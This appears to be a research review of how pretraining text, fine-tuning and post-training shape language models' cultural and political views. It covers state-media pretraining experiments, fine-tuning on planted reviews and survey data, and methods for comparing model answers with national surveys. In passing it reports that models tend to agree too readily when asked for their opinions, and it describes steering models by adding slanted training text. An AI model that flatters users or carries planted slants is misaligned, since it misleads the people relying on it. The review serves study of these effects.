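This pattern makes sense because news reports describe the national economy, not individual household budgets. It also gives a first indication of what a text-trained model can predict. The copies partly captured the expectations Americans held for their country a month after the news appeared, which is different from predicting the economy itself.

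### Continued pretraining on Chinese state media

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied continued pretraining to a model that writes full answers, whereas BERT can only fill gaps. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which Meta had trained mostly on English, and trained three versions of it, one on news scripted by the Chinese state, one on other state-controlled media, and one on ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, an open multilingual collection. They asked each version questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics, and compared its answers with those of a Llama 2 tuned to follow instructions but given no additional pretraining.

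After training on only 6,400 documents of scripted news, the model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of the comparisons. If the added text had no effect, the figure would be about 50%. The project page *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* (2026) reports that scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese media and especially than general web text.

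Improved fluency in Chinese can't fully explain the changes in Llama 2's Chinese answers, because the answers changed by different amounts depending on which of the three Chinese collections the model was trained on. The explanation was plausible because Llama 2 had seen little Chinese, so training on any Chinese text might have changed its answers by making it better at the language.

The version trained on ordinary web pages was a baseline, but it is the most relevant of the three to national-language web text. Nobody chose those pages for their politics, yet training on them still made the model more favourable to the Chinese government. Chinese pages may be more favourable to that government than the English pages Llama 2 had learned from, or the shift may come from state news copied onto some of the Chinese pages. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

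The Chinese web contains a lot of copied state news. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX for documents that shared many five-word sequences with state-coordinated media and found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, nearly a quarter matched. UC San Diego reports that only about 12% of the matching documents were on known government or news sites, so counting official web addresses would miss most of them.

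The 80% figure measures how often the trained model's answers were more favourable to the Chinese government, not how much more favourable they were. Slightly warmer wording in most answers could produce it as easily as open propaganda. After training on Chinese state media, the model also became more favourable to the government when answering in other languages, especially traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters, and therefore tokens, with the training text.

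Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so they looked for the same pattern in the models' outputs. Given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, commercial models completed it correctly 3–10% of the time, which suggests that their training data contained such phrases. Nine people then compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases. For questions about other subjects, the result was no different from chance. Across 37 countries that each have one dominant language, models were more favourable to governments of countries with less press freedom when answering in the national language than in English, but there was little difference for countries with the freest press.

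These audits are consistent with the training experiment, and the researchers report the same pattern in newer models. But the comparison of countries is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, and post-training might also differ between languages. The causal evidence comes from one model, Llama 2, and one country's politics.

### Separating the language from the content

Training a model on Korean web text changes both the language it is trained in and the opinions in its training data. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) kept the content fixed by using translations. They fine-tuned copies of mT5, a multilingual model, on the same Bible passages in Farsi, Hindi, Korean or Russian, and did the same with the Quran. For comparison, they used sentences from Wikipedia and English news articles from the *New Yorker*, Reuters and Fox News.

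To measure the model's values, they used 237 sentences based on the World Values Survey. Each sentence had a gap and two possible answers, such as whether it is "important" or "unimportant" to do interesting work. They gave the model these sentences in 13 languages and counted the more probable option as its answer. Most of the analysis concerns the smallest mT5, which has 300 million parameters.

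Fine-tuning the model on 2,000 sentences of scripture changed 9–43% of its answers, depending on the languages involved. On average, only 14% of those changes were unique to one fine-tuning language. For a given test language, mostly the same answers changed whether the model was fine-tuned on the text in Farsi or in Korean. This is the main evidence against the idea that fine-tuning on text in a country's language gives a model that country's values.

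How strongly this result counts against that idea depends on what the texts contained. The Korean Bible is a translation, so it reflects present-day Koreans' views on work or migration no more than the Russian Bible does. Choenni and colleagues showed that the language of a text contributes little by itself, but they did not test text that Koreans had written for one another.

The Wikipedia sentences and news articles changed 7–35% of the answers, not far below the share changed by the scripture. Among the news sources, Reuters, chosen as the neutral one, tended to change the most. The direction of the changes was also not what one would expect if the model were absorbing the values of a religious text. Averaged over the four fine-tuning languages, training on the Quran raised the correlation between the model's German answers and the survey results for Germany by 0.18, and lowered the correlation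 between its Urdu answers and the results for Pakistan by 0.08.

The researchers then estimated which training sentences had most influenced each change. Where fine-tuning on two different languages had caused the same change, fewer than 5% of the most influential sentences were translations of each other. If the meaning of particular verses had caused the changes, the same verses should have been influential in both languages. The researchers conclude that the meaning of the fine-tuning text may not be the main reason for the changes.

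Part of this probably comes from counting changed answers. If the model gives one option 51% and the other 49%, almost any further training can reverse the order, so the number of changed answers depends as much on how close the original probabilities were as on the text. The original mT5's answers correlated poorly with the survey data, and presumably few of them were firm. Content did have one visible effect, on questions about religion, where the number of changed answers differed most between sources. Still, the study is a good reason to distrust any experiment that reports only that answers changed. A convincing experiment also needs a comparison text and a predicted direction of change, and the Llama 2 experiment had both.

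Other work suggests that the content of training text matters more than its language. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes an experiment by Jinnai in which a model trained on English examples of Japanese moral norms outperformed one trained on Japanese examples of Western norms. The training used pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so it resembles post-training more than pretraining on web text.

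*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) summarises a 2021 study in which Yang and Roberts trained word embeddings on two Chinese-language encyclopedias. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words around it. One encyclopedia was Baidu Baike, which is heavily censored, and the other was Chinese Wikipedia, which is uncensored but blocked in China. The embeddings trained on Baidu Baike had more negative associations with democracy, elections and collective action. Language can't explain the difference, since both encyclopedias are in Chinese, but censorship might, and so might differences between the people who write them. Embeddings are also much simpler than models that write essays, so the result may not apply to those models.

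### Training on communities and on survey answers

Web pages seldom include information about who wrote them, so it is hard to train a model on one population's writing. Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik addressed this in OpinionGPT by using posts from Reddit communities, some of them national, because the community indicates who is likely to be posting. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele, the OpinionGPT team trained eleven adapters for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, each for a group defined by region, politics, gender or age. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters trained on the new text while the original model stays unchanged. Users can choose which group's answer to read.

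The developers found that separate adapters on this model captured the groups' leanings more precisely than retraining all of a smaller model. They changed both the model size and the training method, so either could explain the difference. A national community on Reddit is also a self-selected group in which a few people may write most of the posts, so an adapter that matches the community very well could be a poor match for the country.

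Survey data avoid that problem, because pollsters choose the sample and each respondent answers once. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, collected 3,362 questions from established opinion surveys, with about 70,000 pairs of a population group and the distribution of its answers. They fine-tuned models to predict that distribution from the group and the question.

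*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* reports that fine-tuning on survey data reduced the distance between predicted and real answers by 32–46% compared with the best earlier methods, and that the improvement held for surveys and groups that were not in the training data. According to the paper, web text is less effective training data because it rarely links an opinion explicitly to the group that holds it.

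A model trained on survey data learns little about which subjects people raise unprompted. Survey training is better for learning how Finns would answer a question about nuclear power in 2050, but the forum posts are a better source for learning whether they would bring up nuclear power at all.

### Whether a change spreads to new topics

An account of the year 2050 will often cover subjects that the added text hardly mentions, so it matters whether a bias learned on one subject carries over to others. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested this in September 2026. They compared models with 63 demographic profiles from China, Slovakia and the United States on a single World Values Survey question about how important God is in the respondent's life, rated from 1 to 10. The five profiles on which each model did worst were all American for Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, and all Chinese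 for Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model.

The training data for each model consisted of its five groups' most common answers to survey questions, excluding any about religion. There were 1,180 examples for Bielik and 1,003 for Qwen. Because none of them covered religion, a model could improve on the question about God only by learning something more general than the answer itself.

After training, the distance between Bielik's distribution of answers and the survey's fell for all five groups, by 16.8% on average. Before training, Bielik had answered 5 about 90% of the time when given the profile of an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, whereas 37% of such men had answered 10. Qwen's answers moved further from the survey for four of the five groups after training, and its average distance grew by 13.9%.

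Czolgowski and Iyasele take the Bielik result as evidence that the model had learned transferable patterns about Americans. The results for other nationalities suggest a simpler explanation, that the training pushed the answers up the scale regardless of the profile. Bielik's answers to Slovak profiles improved by 10.4%, although it had received no Slovak data, and its answers to Chinese profiles became 50.2% worse. Americans and Slovaks tend to answer this question with fairly high numbers, while about half of the Chinese respondents answered 1, so a general upward shift would produce all of these results. The researchers explain the side effects the same way. A model can make that shift without learning anything about religion in America, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations because it used only one test question, in which a higher number always means more religious.

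After the training, the five profiles that Bielik represented worst were all of older Chinese people. A developer who checked only the average over the profiles outside the training set would have missed this, because gains and losses among those profiles nearly cancelled out, leaving no statistically significant change.

Other studies found limits to this spread. The model trained on altered restaurant reviews extended the planted praise to companies that did not appear in the reviews, but did not reliably extend the planted criticism to new cities. In the audit of commercial models, Chinese and English answers differed on questions about China but not on others. Suh and colleagues' survey-trained models also improved on new surveys, but their training included thousands of questions on a broad range of subjects. National web text is broad too, so a model trained on it might generalise in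 the same way. None of these experiments tested that by training a model on a country's ordinary web text and then asking about a subject the text didn't cover, such as a technology that doesn't exist yet.

### How much text it takes

Compared with pretraining, the amounts of text in these experiments are tiny.

| Experiment | Model | Added text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czolgowski and Iyasele | Bielik, 11 billion parameters | 1,180 survey answers | Distance from survey fell 16.8% for the groups in training |
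| Choenni and colleagues | mT5, 300 million | 2,000 sentences of scripture | 9–43% of answers changed |
| Waight and colleagues | Llama 2, 13 billion | 6,400 scripted news documents | More pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons |
| Chu and colleagues | BERT | About 12,600 news sentences | Correlation with survey 0.46, up from 0.27 |
| Susaiyah and colleagues | GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, 125 million | About 300,000 altered reviews | Sentiment followed the planted proportions |

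The results are in different units, so the table can't show which text was most effective. When Choenni and colleagues increased the training text from 2,000 sentences to 10,000, the number of changed answers usually grew, though for German it sometimes shrank. In Urdu, about half of all answers changed.

Training on the same text repeatedly partly makes up for having little of it. Chu and colleagues trained on each week of news 20 times, and Susaiyah and colleagues trained on the altered reviews 30 times. Susaiyah and colleagues had first tried between 1 and 200 passes over the Bible and found that 5 to 30 worked best. With fewer passes the output was too random, and with more it became monotonous. Pretraining normally makes far fewer passes over most documents.

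Text added after pretraining also influences a model more than the same text would during pretraining, because the model is trained on it last and with nothing else mixed in. If state-coordinated documents make up 1.64% of Chinese web pages, a sample containing 6,400 of them would normally also contain about 384,000 other pages, many unrelated to politics and some contradicting the state-coordinated ones. The answers of the Llama 2 version trained on general Chinese web text, which roughly resembles that mixture, also became more favourable to the government, but less so than those of the version trained only on scripted news.

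## Comparing a model's answers with national surveys

Most people use models whose developers keep the training text secret and don't let outsiders retrain them. To find out whose views such a model expresses, researchers usually ask it questions that pollsters have already asked thousands of people, and check whose answers it matches best. This doesn't show how the model came to answer that way. A model that answers like a Dane may have learned to from Danish web pages, from the people who rated its answers during post-training, or from English text by writers who agree with Danes.

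### From a questionnaire to a distribution

Many of these studies take their questions from the World Values Survey, whose 2017–2022 wave reached 93,728 people in 64 countries (Czolgowski and Iyasele). Researchers first remove questions that make no sense for a model or that only work in one country. For example, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) left out questions about local political parties and the respondent's own health.

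Researchers then put each remaining question to the model, with a letter for each answer option. If the developer discloses the model's probabilities, one call per question is enough. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took the probability of each letter as the next token, ignored all other tokens, and rescaled the letter probabilities to add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives 24% to A, 12% to B, 3% to C, 1% to D, and the other 60% to tokens that aren't answers. Its rescaled distribution is 60% A, 30% B, 7.5% C and 2.5% D. If the probabilities are hidden, researchers can ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask once and give that answer 100%.

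Researchers calculate the share of each country's respondents who chose each option. Surveys supply a weight for each respondent to correct for groups that the pollsters reached too often or too seldom. Researchers then reduce the respondents' distribution and the model's to a score, and the choice of score affects what a study can find.

### Similarity on a single question

Survey options often have an order, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much" and "not at all". If everyone in a country answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is nearly right and one that answers "not at all" is completely wrong. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used a score that takes the order into account:

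similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement that turns one distribution into the other, where shifting one person to a neighbouring option counts as one step. For ordered options, W equals the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' cumulative shares at each option.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
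| Model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| People, cumulative | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Model, cumulative | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Gap | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 1.0. Dividing this sum by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 0.67. Researchers repeat this calculation for every question and average the similarities.

This model scores 0.67 even though it exactly reverses the distribution of public opinion. A model that gave every option 25% would score 0.83, while one that always chose A, the most popular answer, would also score 0.67. The score therefore favours models that spread their answers over models that concentrate on one option, even when that option is the most popular. It is most useful for comparing groups, for instance to see whether the same model's answers are closer to those of Danes or Americans.

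### Share in favour across many topics

Rystrøm and colleagues use another score, based on the share of opinions in favour of each topic. They ignore neutral answers, so a model that produces seven opinions in favour, one against and two with no clear position has a share of 7/8, or 0.875. They then rank the topics from most to least supported, once for the model and once for a country, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same.

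This score doesn't measure the level of support. If 80% of a population accepts divorce, 60% accepts abortion and 10% accepts bribery, a model with shares of 40%, 30% and 5% gets a perfect correlation while being far too disapproving. Most of the countries in the study also had correlations between 0.7 and 0.95 with one another, so a model could correlate well with Denmark without having learned anything specific to Denmark. The informative comparison is again between countries.

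### Position on the cultural map

The Inglehart-Welzel cultural map places countries on a chart using answers to ten survey questions on subjects such as happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority and the importance of God. Principal component analysis produces the chart's two axes, which are the weighted sums of the answers that capture as much as possible of the variation between respondents. One axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and environmental protection. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

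*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) gives the final conversion from the two sums, PC1 and PC2, to map coordinates:

x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

Researchers ask a model the same ten questions, use the weights they calculated from people's answers to turn the model's answers into a point, and measure the straight-line distance from that point to each country's.

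The map is easy to read, but it reduces each country to one average point, which hides disagreement within the country. Two populations can also reach the same point through different answers. Using human weights assumes that a model's answers to different questions are related in the way people's are, an assumption that Rystrøm and colleagues criticise in studies using a similar method. *GYROval* (2026), which tests models on two axes from the same survey tradition, doesn't place them on a country map because its scores for models and the published scores for countries are in different units. It adds that the underlying index doesn't work in the same way in all cultural zones.

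### How post-training changes whose opinions appear

Santurkar and colleagues used 1,498 questions from Pew polls of Americans to compare nine models with the general public and with 60 demographic groups. Every group was closer to the general public than any model was. For most models, the mismatch with the general public was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

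The nine models included both base models and post-trained ones. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics, and to those of Protestants and Catholics. The answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of people who were liberal, well educated and well paid.

| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
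| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The post-trained model, text-davinci-003, scored lower for every group, including the liberals it matched best, mostly because its answers lacked the disagreement found within each group. It typically gave more than 99% of its probability to one option, and its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%, higher than among Democrats. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers came close to the most common answers of liberals and moderates. But as in the worked example, a model that always gives a group's most common answer still gets a mediocre similarity score. The new order of the groups indicates whose most common answers the model tends to give.

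The base models' higher scores should be read with some caution for the same reason. Ada, the smallest of OpenAI's models in the study, matched the general public best. When the researchers told the models which group to imitate, all of them except ada became somewhat more like that group. This suggests that ada scored well because its answers were spread out, which raises the score, and not because it had learned more about Americans than the larger models had.

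The people who rated answers during post-training could have changed whose opinions the models express. OpenAI had reported that the raters for an earlier model were mostly young and college-educated, and that almost none were 65 or older. The post-trained models best matched groups that resemble those raters, and all nine models matched people over 65 poorly. But information about the raters for OpenAI's commercial models is not public, and the models differed in more than post-training. A post-trained model from AI21 Labs matched largely the same groups as the base models.

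There is also evidence against a general effect of training on human ratings. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) varied how much of this training an Anthropic model received, and were surprised to find no strong effect on which countries' opinions its answers resembled. The raters were mainly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. Perhaps ratings from a broader group shift a model's answers less towards one part of the population, or perhaps shifts between groups of Americans are too small to affect a comparison of countries.

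The examples in post-training may matter as well as the ratings. The AI company Cohere (2026) studied the data at different stages of training and found that post-training data was much less culturally diverse than earlier data. A model would then see material on many cultures during multilingual pretraining, but far fewer ways of answering during post-training.

Some of the tilt towards richer and better-educated people may come from web text rather than post-training. *Implicit bias in digital health*, a study of attitudes to public health, found that models reproduced survey answers more accurately for internet users, for people with higher incomes and more education, and for countries where more people are online. Differences in who writes web text would produce this pattern, although internet users also differ from other people in many other ways.

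### Naming a country and translating the question

Durmus and colleagues tested whether naming a country or writing in its language brings a model's answers closer to that country's views, using 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls. Their score used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two distributions but ignores the order of the answer options.

When the questions were in English and named no country, the model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked how someone from a particular country would respond, the model gave answers most similar to that country's. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish had no such effect. In Russian, the model still answered more like Americans and Canadians than like Russians.

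One survey question was whether the government should be able to stop people from publicly calling for violent protests. In English, the model correctly predicted that most Turks would say yes, as 57% of Turkish respondents had. In Turkish, with no country named, it contradicted this majority view, answering that people should be free to say such things because freedom of expression is a basic right.

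Naming a country can also make a model exaggerate that country's views. About 31% of both Russians and Americans told pollsters that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model chose that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% when asked about a Russian. It had apparently learned that Russia is conservative, but not how Russians divide on the question.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used the cultural map in a much larger test of the effect of naming a country. They asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, to answer the ten questions in English as "an average human being", and then as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. To reduce the effect of wording, they averaged the answers over ten versions of the instruction for every model except GPT-3. When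 no country was named, all five models' answers leaned towards self-expression values and most resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The table gives some of GPT-4o's distances from the survey results.

| Place | Distance with no country named | Distance with the country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
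| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all 107 | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Naming the country in the prompt brought GPT-4o's answers closer to the survey answers for 71% of the places, and the two GPT-4 models before it did slightly better. GPT-4o's default answers were closer to Finland's than to any other country's, but they moved far away when the prompt asked it to answer as a Finn. The model may have an exaggerated picture of Finns, as it does of Russians. The default match can't come from the model trying to answer as a Finn would, so a model's position next to Finland on the map is poor evidence that it learned its values from Finnish text.

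Wedgwood and colleagues repeated the comparison in July 2026 with newer models, 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of language and country. They separated four kinds of prompt that earlier studies had often treated as equivalent. One was just the translated question. The other three added to it a statement such as "I am from Egypt", an instruction to answer as if from Egypt, or a request to predict how someone from Egypt would answer. The figures below show how much closer each prompt brought the answers to the survey, compared with the same question in English with nothing added. A negative number means the answers moved further away.

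| Model | Translation only | User's country stated | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Three years after Durmus and colleagues' study, translation alone still barely changed the match or made it slightly worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with any prompt that mentioned the country. Gemini's results are less complete because it gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the prediction questions.

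The improvements look small compared with the initial distances, which were between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model gave only one answer per question, which can't match a divided population, so some distance would remain even if the model always gave the best one. For example, if people split 40/30/20/10 across answers A to D, the best single answer is B, which still leaves a distance of 0.27.

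The predictions improved most for countries whose values differ visibly from those of English-speaking countries, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and least for Britain, Canada and the United States. They were good on religion but poor on trust in institutions. In an error directly relevant to writing about the future, GPT-5.4 predicted that people in Argentina and Colombia would be slightly more optimistic about science and technology than the world average, but the survey found them less optimistic.

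These results fit the wider literature. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) notes that studies have repeatedly found models' answers to resemble those of people in the United States or other Western countries, including when researchers ask in another language. It also mentions an exception, a study that used a different questionnaire and found that GPT-4's answers matched Chinese values better than American ones.

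### Imagined interviews in four languages

Rystrøm and colleagues reached a different conclusion about language. They tested three of Google's Gemma models, three OLMo models and three OpenAI models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Users seldom give an assistant a questionnaire, and models tend to agree too readily when asked directly for their opinions. So the researchers asked each model to imagine someone interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic, and to summarise what each one said. The prompts named no country, so the language was the only clue to where the citizens lived.

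According to an earlier version of the study, the team built its prompts from 35 survey topics, such as abortion, tax evasion, confidence in the press and government monitoring of email. It combined five wordings of each topic with ten wordings of the request to make 1,750 prompts, then drew 300 for each model and language. The team translated these with GPT-3.5 and checked the translations. After it removed replies in the wrong language or format, between 111 and 299 replies remained for each model and language.

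Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, classified each imagined citizen as for, against or neither. It agreed with the researchers' labels on 91% of 200 test statements. The researchers then compared the share of imagined citizens in favour on each topic with the share in the survey.

Imagined interviews let a model express disagreement. An assistant may be able to describe a split in opinion within one reply even when it can't reproduce that split across many separate replies, as Jang and colleagues found with GPT-4o. However, the model is describing other people, so what it writes about ten Danes may differ from the advice it would give a Danish user.

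Danish and Dutch are each spoken mainly in one country, although several million Belgians speak Dutch. This makes them better than English and Portuguese, which several countries share, for testing where a model's values come from. If models learn values mainly from pretraining text, Danish prompts should produce the opinions of Danes. If the values come mainly from post-training, which is mostly in English, the answers should be closer to American opinions.

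The researchers also tested whether models that are better at a language match its speakers' values more closely. They measured skill with standard tests, including one on Danish idioms and one based on the Brazilian bar exam. They also controlled for how consistently each model answered, since inconsistent answers lower the correlation.

| Language | Models closer to the US than to local values | Link between skill and match: Gemma | OLMo | OpenAI |
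|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 1 of 9 | Positive | Positive | None |
| Dutch | 0 of 9 | Positive | Positive | None |
| English | 9 of 9 | Positive | None | Negative |
| Portuguese | 9 of 9 | Positive | None | Negative |

"None" means that the link was not statistically significant. For English, "local" values are those of other English-speaking countries, such as Britain and Kenya.

Models that were more skilled in a language did not consistently match its speakers' answers better. OpenAI's more capable models matched Portuguese speakers less well, while the larger Gemma models matched them better. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain level of skill to follow the instructions at all, and that above that level other influences, such as the preferences of developers and raters, matter more. This explanation is tentative because each family included only three models.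 Even the best correlation with a population was about 0.7.

The Danish and Dutch results support the idea that a model picks up a country's values from text in its language, and Rystrøm and colleagues propose that text from a single country keeps a model from leaning toward American values. But a model could also match Danes and Dutch people well without having learned anything from their web pages, if it expressed the same default values in every language. In Tao and colleagues' study, the same three OpenAI products, though not necessarily the same versions, already gave answers close to those of northern Europeans when asked in English. GPT-4-turbo was 0.21 from the Netherlands on the cultural map, GPT-4o was 0.45 from it, and GPT-3.5-turbo was 0.74 from Denmark.

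To separate the explanations, researchers could check whether a model's English answers also match Danes better than Americans, but Rystrøm and colleagues compared the English answers only with English-speaking countries. Turkish offers some evidence because it is also tied mainly to one country, and that country is far from northern Europe on the map. If text from a single country were enough, Turkish prompts should have produced Turkish opinions, but in Durmus and colleagues' study they did not. That study tested one older model with a different method, so it doesn't settle the matter. Rystrøm and colleagues recommend repeating their test in languages such as Japanese.

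### Advice to people in ten countries

An audit from April 2026, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, scored advice instead of survey answers. Its ten dilemmas included whether to accept an arranged marriage, leave a degree chosen by one's parents, or contradict a manager, and each ended by asking the model what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them for users in ten countries. American users appeared only in an English version with no country named. For each of the other nine countries there were three versions: in the local language, in the local language with the country named, and in English with the country named. This produced 840 responses. (The paper counts seven languages, though its table of countries lists nine.)

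Two other models rated the advice from 1, strongly collectivist, to 5, strongly individualist. The audit then subtracted a figure for each country's values, calculated from the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figure. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and was 0.82 for India. Japan was the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the survey figure on average, by 0.43 points. The audit attributes this to an outdated stereotype of Japan as a hierarchical, group-oriented society.

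The ratings don't support that explanation very well. Advice to Japanese users averaged between 3.5 and 3.9, depending on the version. That is on the individualist side of the scale and almost identical to the advice for Chinese users. The negative result depends on the survey figure for Japan, which was 5.00 for four of the ten dilemmas. Since no advice could score above 5, the gap on those four could not be positive. The audit reports that the reversal remained after leaving out three dilemmas about marriage and gender, but that test still included two of the four dilemmas with a figure of 5.00.

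A national average of 5.00 is suspicious because, if it is at the very end of the answer scale as the audit says, every respondent must have given the most extreme answer. More likely, the calculation gave 5 to the most individualist country in some larger set and 1 to the least. The figure would then show Japan's rank among countries, and subtracting a rank from a rating of advice doesn't give a meaningful distance.

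The audit may also have made a more basic error by comparing its dilemmas with the wrong survey questions. It uses question 45 to measure attitudes to divorce, 31 for obedience, 71 for authority and 75 for gender roles. Wedgwood and colleagues, who used the same wave of the survey, list question 45 under traditional authority, 31 under gender equality, and 71 and 75 under trust in institutions. If their list is right, the audit mismatched eight of its ten dilemmas, which would undermine the large gaps for Nigeria and India as much as the reversal for Japan.

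The ratings of the advice don't depend on the survey figures. They averaged 4.23 for American users and were at least 3.5 in every version for every other country except India, where they were close to 3, the balanced point. So the models leaned towards individualist advice but adapted it substantially for Indian users. The audit's comparison of languages doesn't depend on the survey figures either, because it holds the country fixed. When the prompt named the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points less individualist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, with no clear effect on GPT-5.4's.

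## How reliable the survey comparisons are

Survey comparisons treat a model's answers as a measurement of its values. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives nearly the same result, but a model's answer can change when a researcher runs the question again, rewords the instruction or reorders the options. If those changes are as large as the differences between countries, a model whose answers resemble those of Danish respondents may appear closer to Italian respondents when the instruction is reworded.

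### Noise compared with the differences between models

Tao and colleagues had placed OpenAI's models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the cultural map. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad tested the map's reliability. They asked 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers the map's ten questions, and rebuilt the map from survey data for 88 countries.

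They kept the questions fixed and varied the instruction before them. Ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a world citizen", in three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) made 30 wordings. The friendly versions invited the model to share its honest thoughts, while the combative ones demanded a direct answer. Separately, they asked each question ten times in a single wording with different random seeds, the numbers that start a model's random draws. They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

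ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their average. σ_seed measures variation across the ten runs, σ_prompt across the 30 wordings, and σ_culture between the models' average answers. Suppose a model's answers vary by 0.4 points between runs and 0.9 points between wordings, while the models' averages differ by 1.0. The ratio is (0.4 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.3. The noise is larger than the differences between models, so a single answer is too noisy to show how this model differs from the others.

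Of the 117 model-question pairs with enough answers, 49 (42%) had a ratio above 1. The median was 0.87 and the highest was 5.56.

| Model | Median ratio | Questions above 1 | Self-expression (x) | Secular values (y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 2 of 10 | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00 | 0 of 10 | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 4 of 10 | 3.66 | −1.51 |
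| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 6 of 10 | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Yi-6B | 1.65 | 9 of 10 | 3.28 | 0.53 |

GPT-4o was among the noisiest models and the smaller GPT-4o-mini among the steadiest, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more reliable. Claude's true ratios may be higher than reported, because Anthropic doesn't let users set a seed. A steady model's position on the map isn't necessarily believable either. Qwen2.5-3B hardly ever changed its answers, but they were so secular that its position is above the map's plotted range. Nguyen and Ahmad stress that their ratio tests only reliability, which is necessary for a valid measurement but not sufficient.

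Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, which is about GPT-4o's average distance (2.42) from the 107 places in Tao and colleagues' study. It moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. Small changes to a question's wording also affected results. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of using the survey's own "How important is God in your life?", the median ratio for that question was 1.45 rather than 0.95.

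The models still generally leaned towards Western positions with the neutral tone. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place landed in the self-expression half of the map, and their average position was only 0.39 units from the one Tao and colleagues had reported for GPT models. It would help to know where random answers land, because some of this lean could appear by chance. In most countries, fewer than half of people say that most people can be trusted, so a model that chose its answer to that question at random would already lean towards self-expression.

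### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio divides a model's combined noise by the spread between models, so a question on which the models agree can make all of them look unreliable. The questions about homosexuality and abortion use the same ten-point scale, but the models' averages had a spread of 2.16 points on homosexuality and 1.46 on abortion. Gemma 2's combined noise on homosexuality was 1.57 points, a ratio of 0.73. The same noise on abortion would have given a ratio of 1.08. Adding a model with very different answers would widen the spread and lower the other models' ratios without changing their answers.

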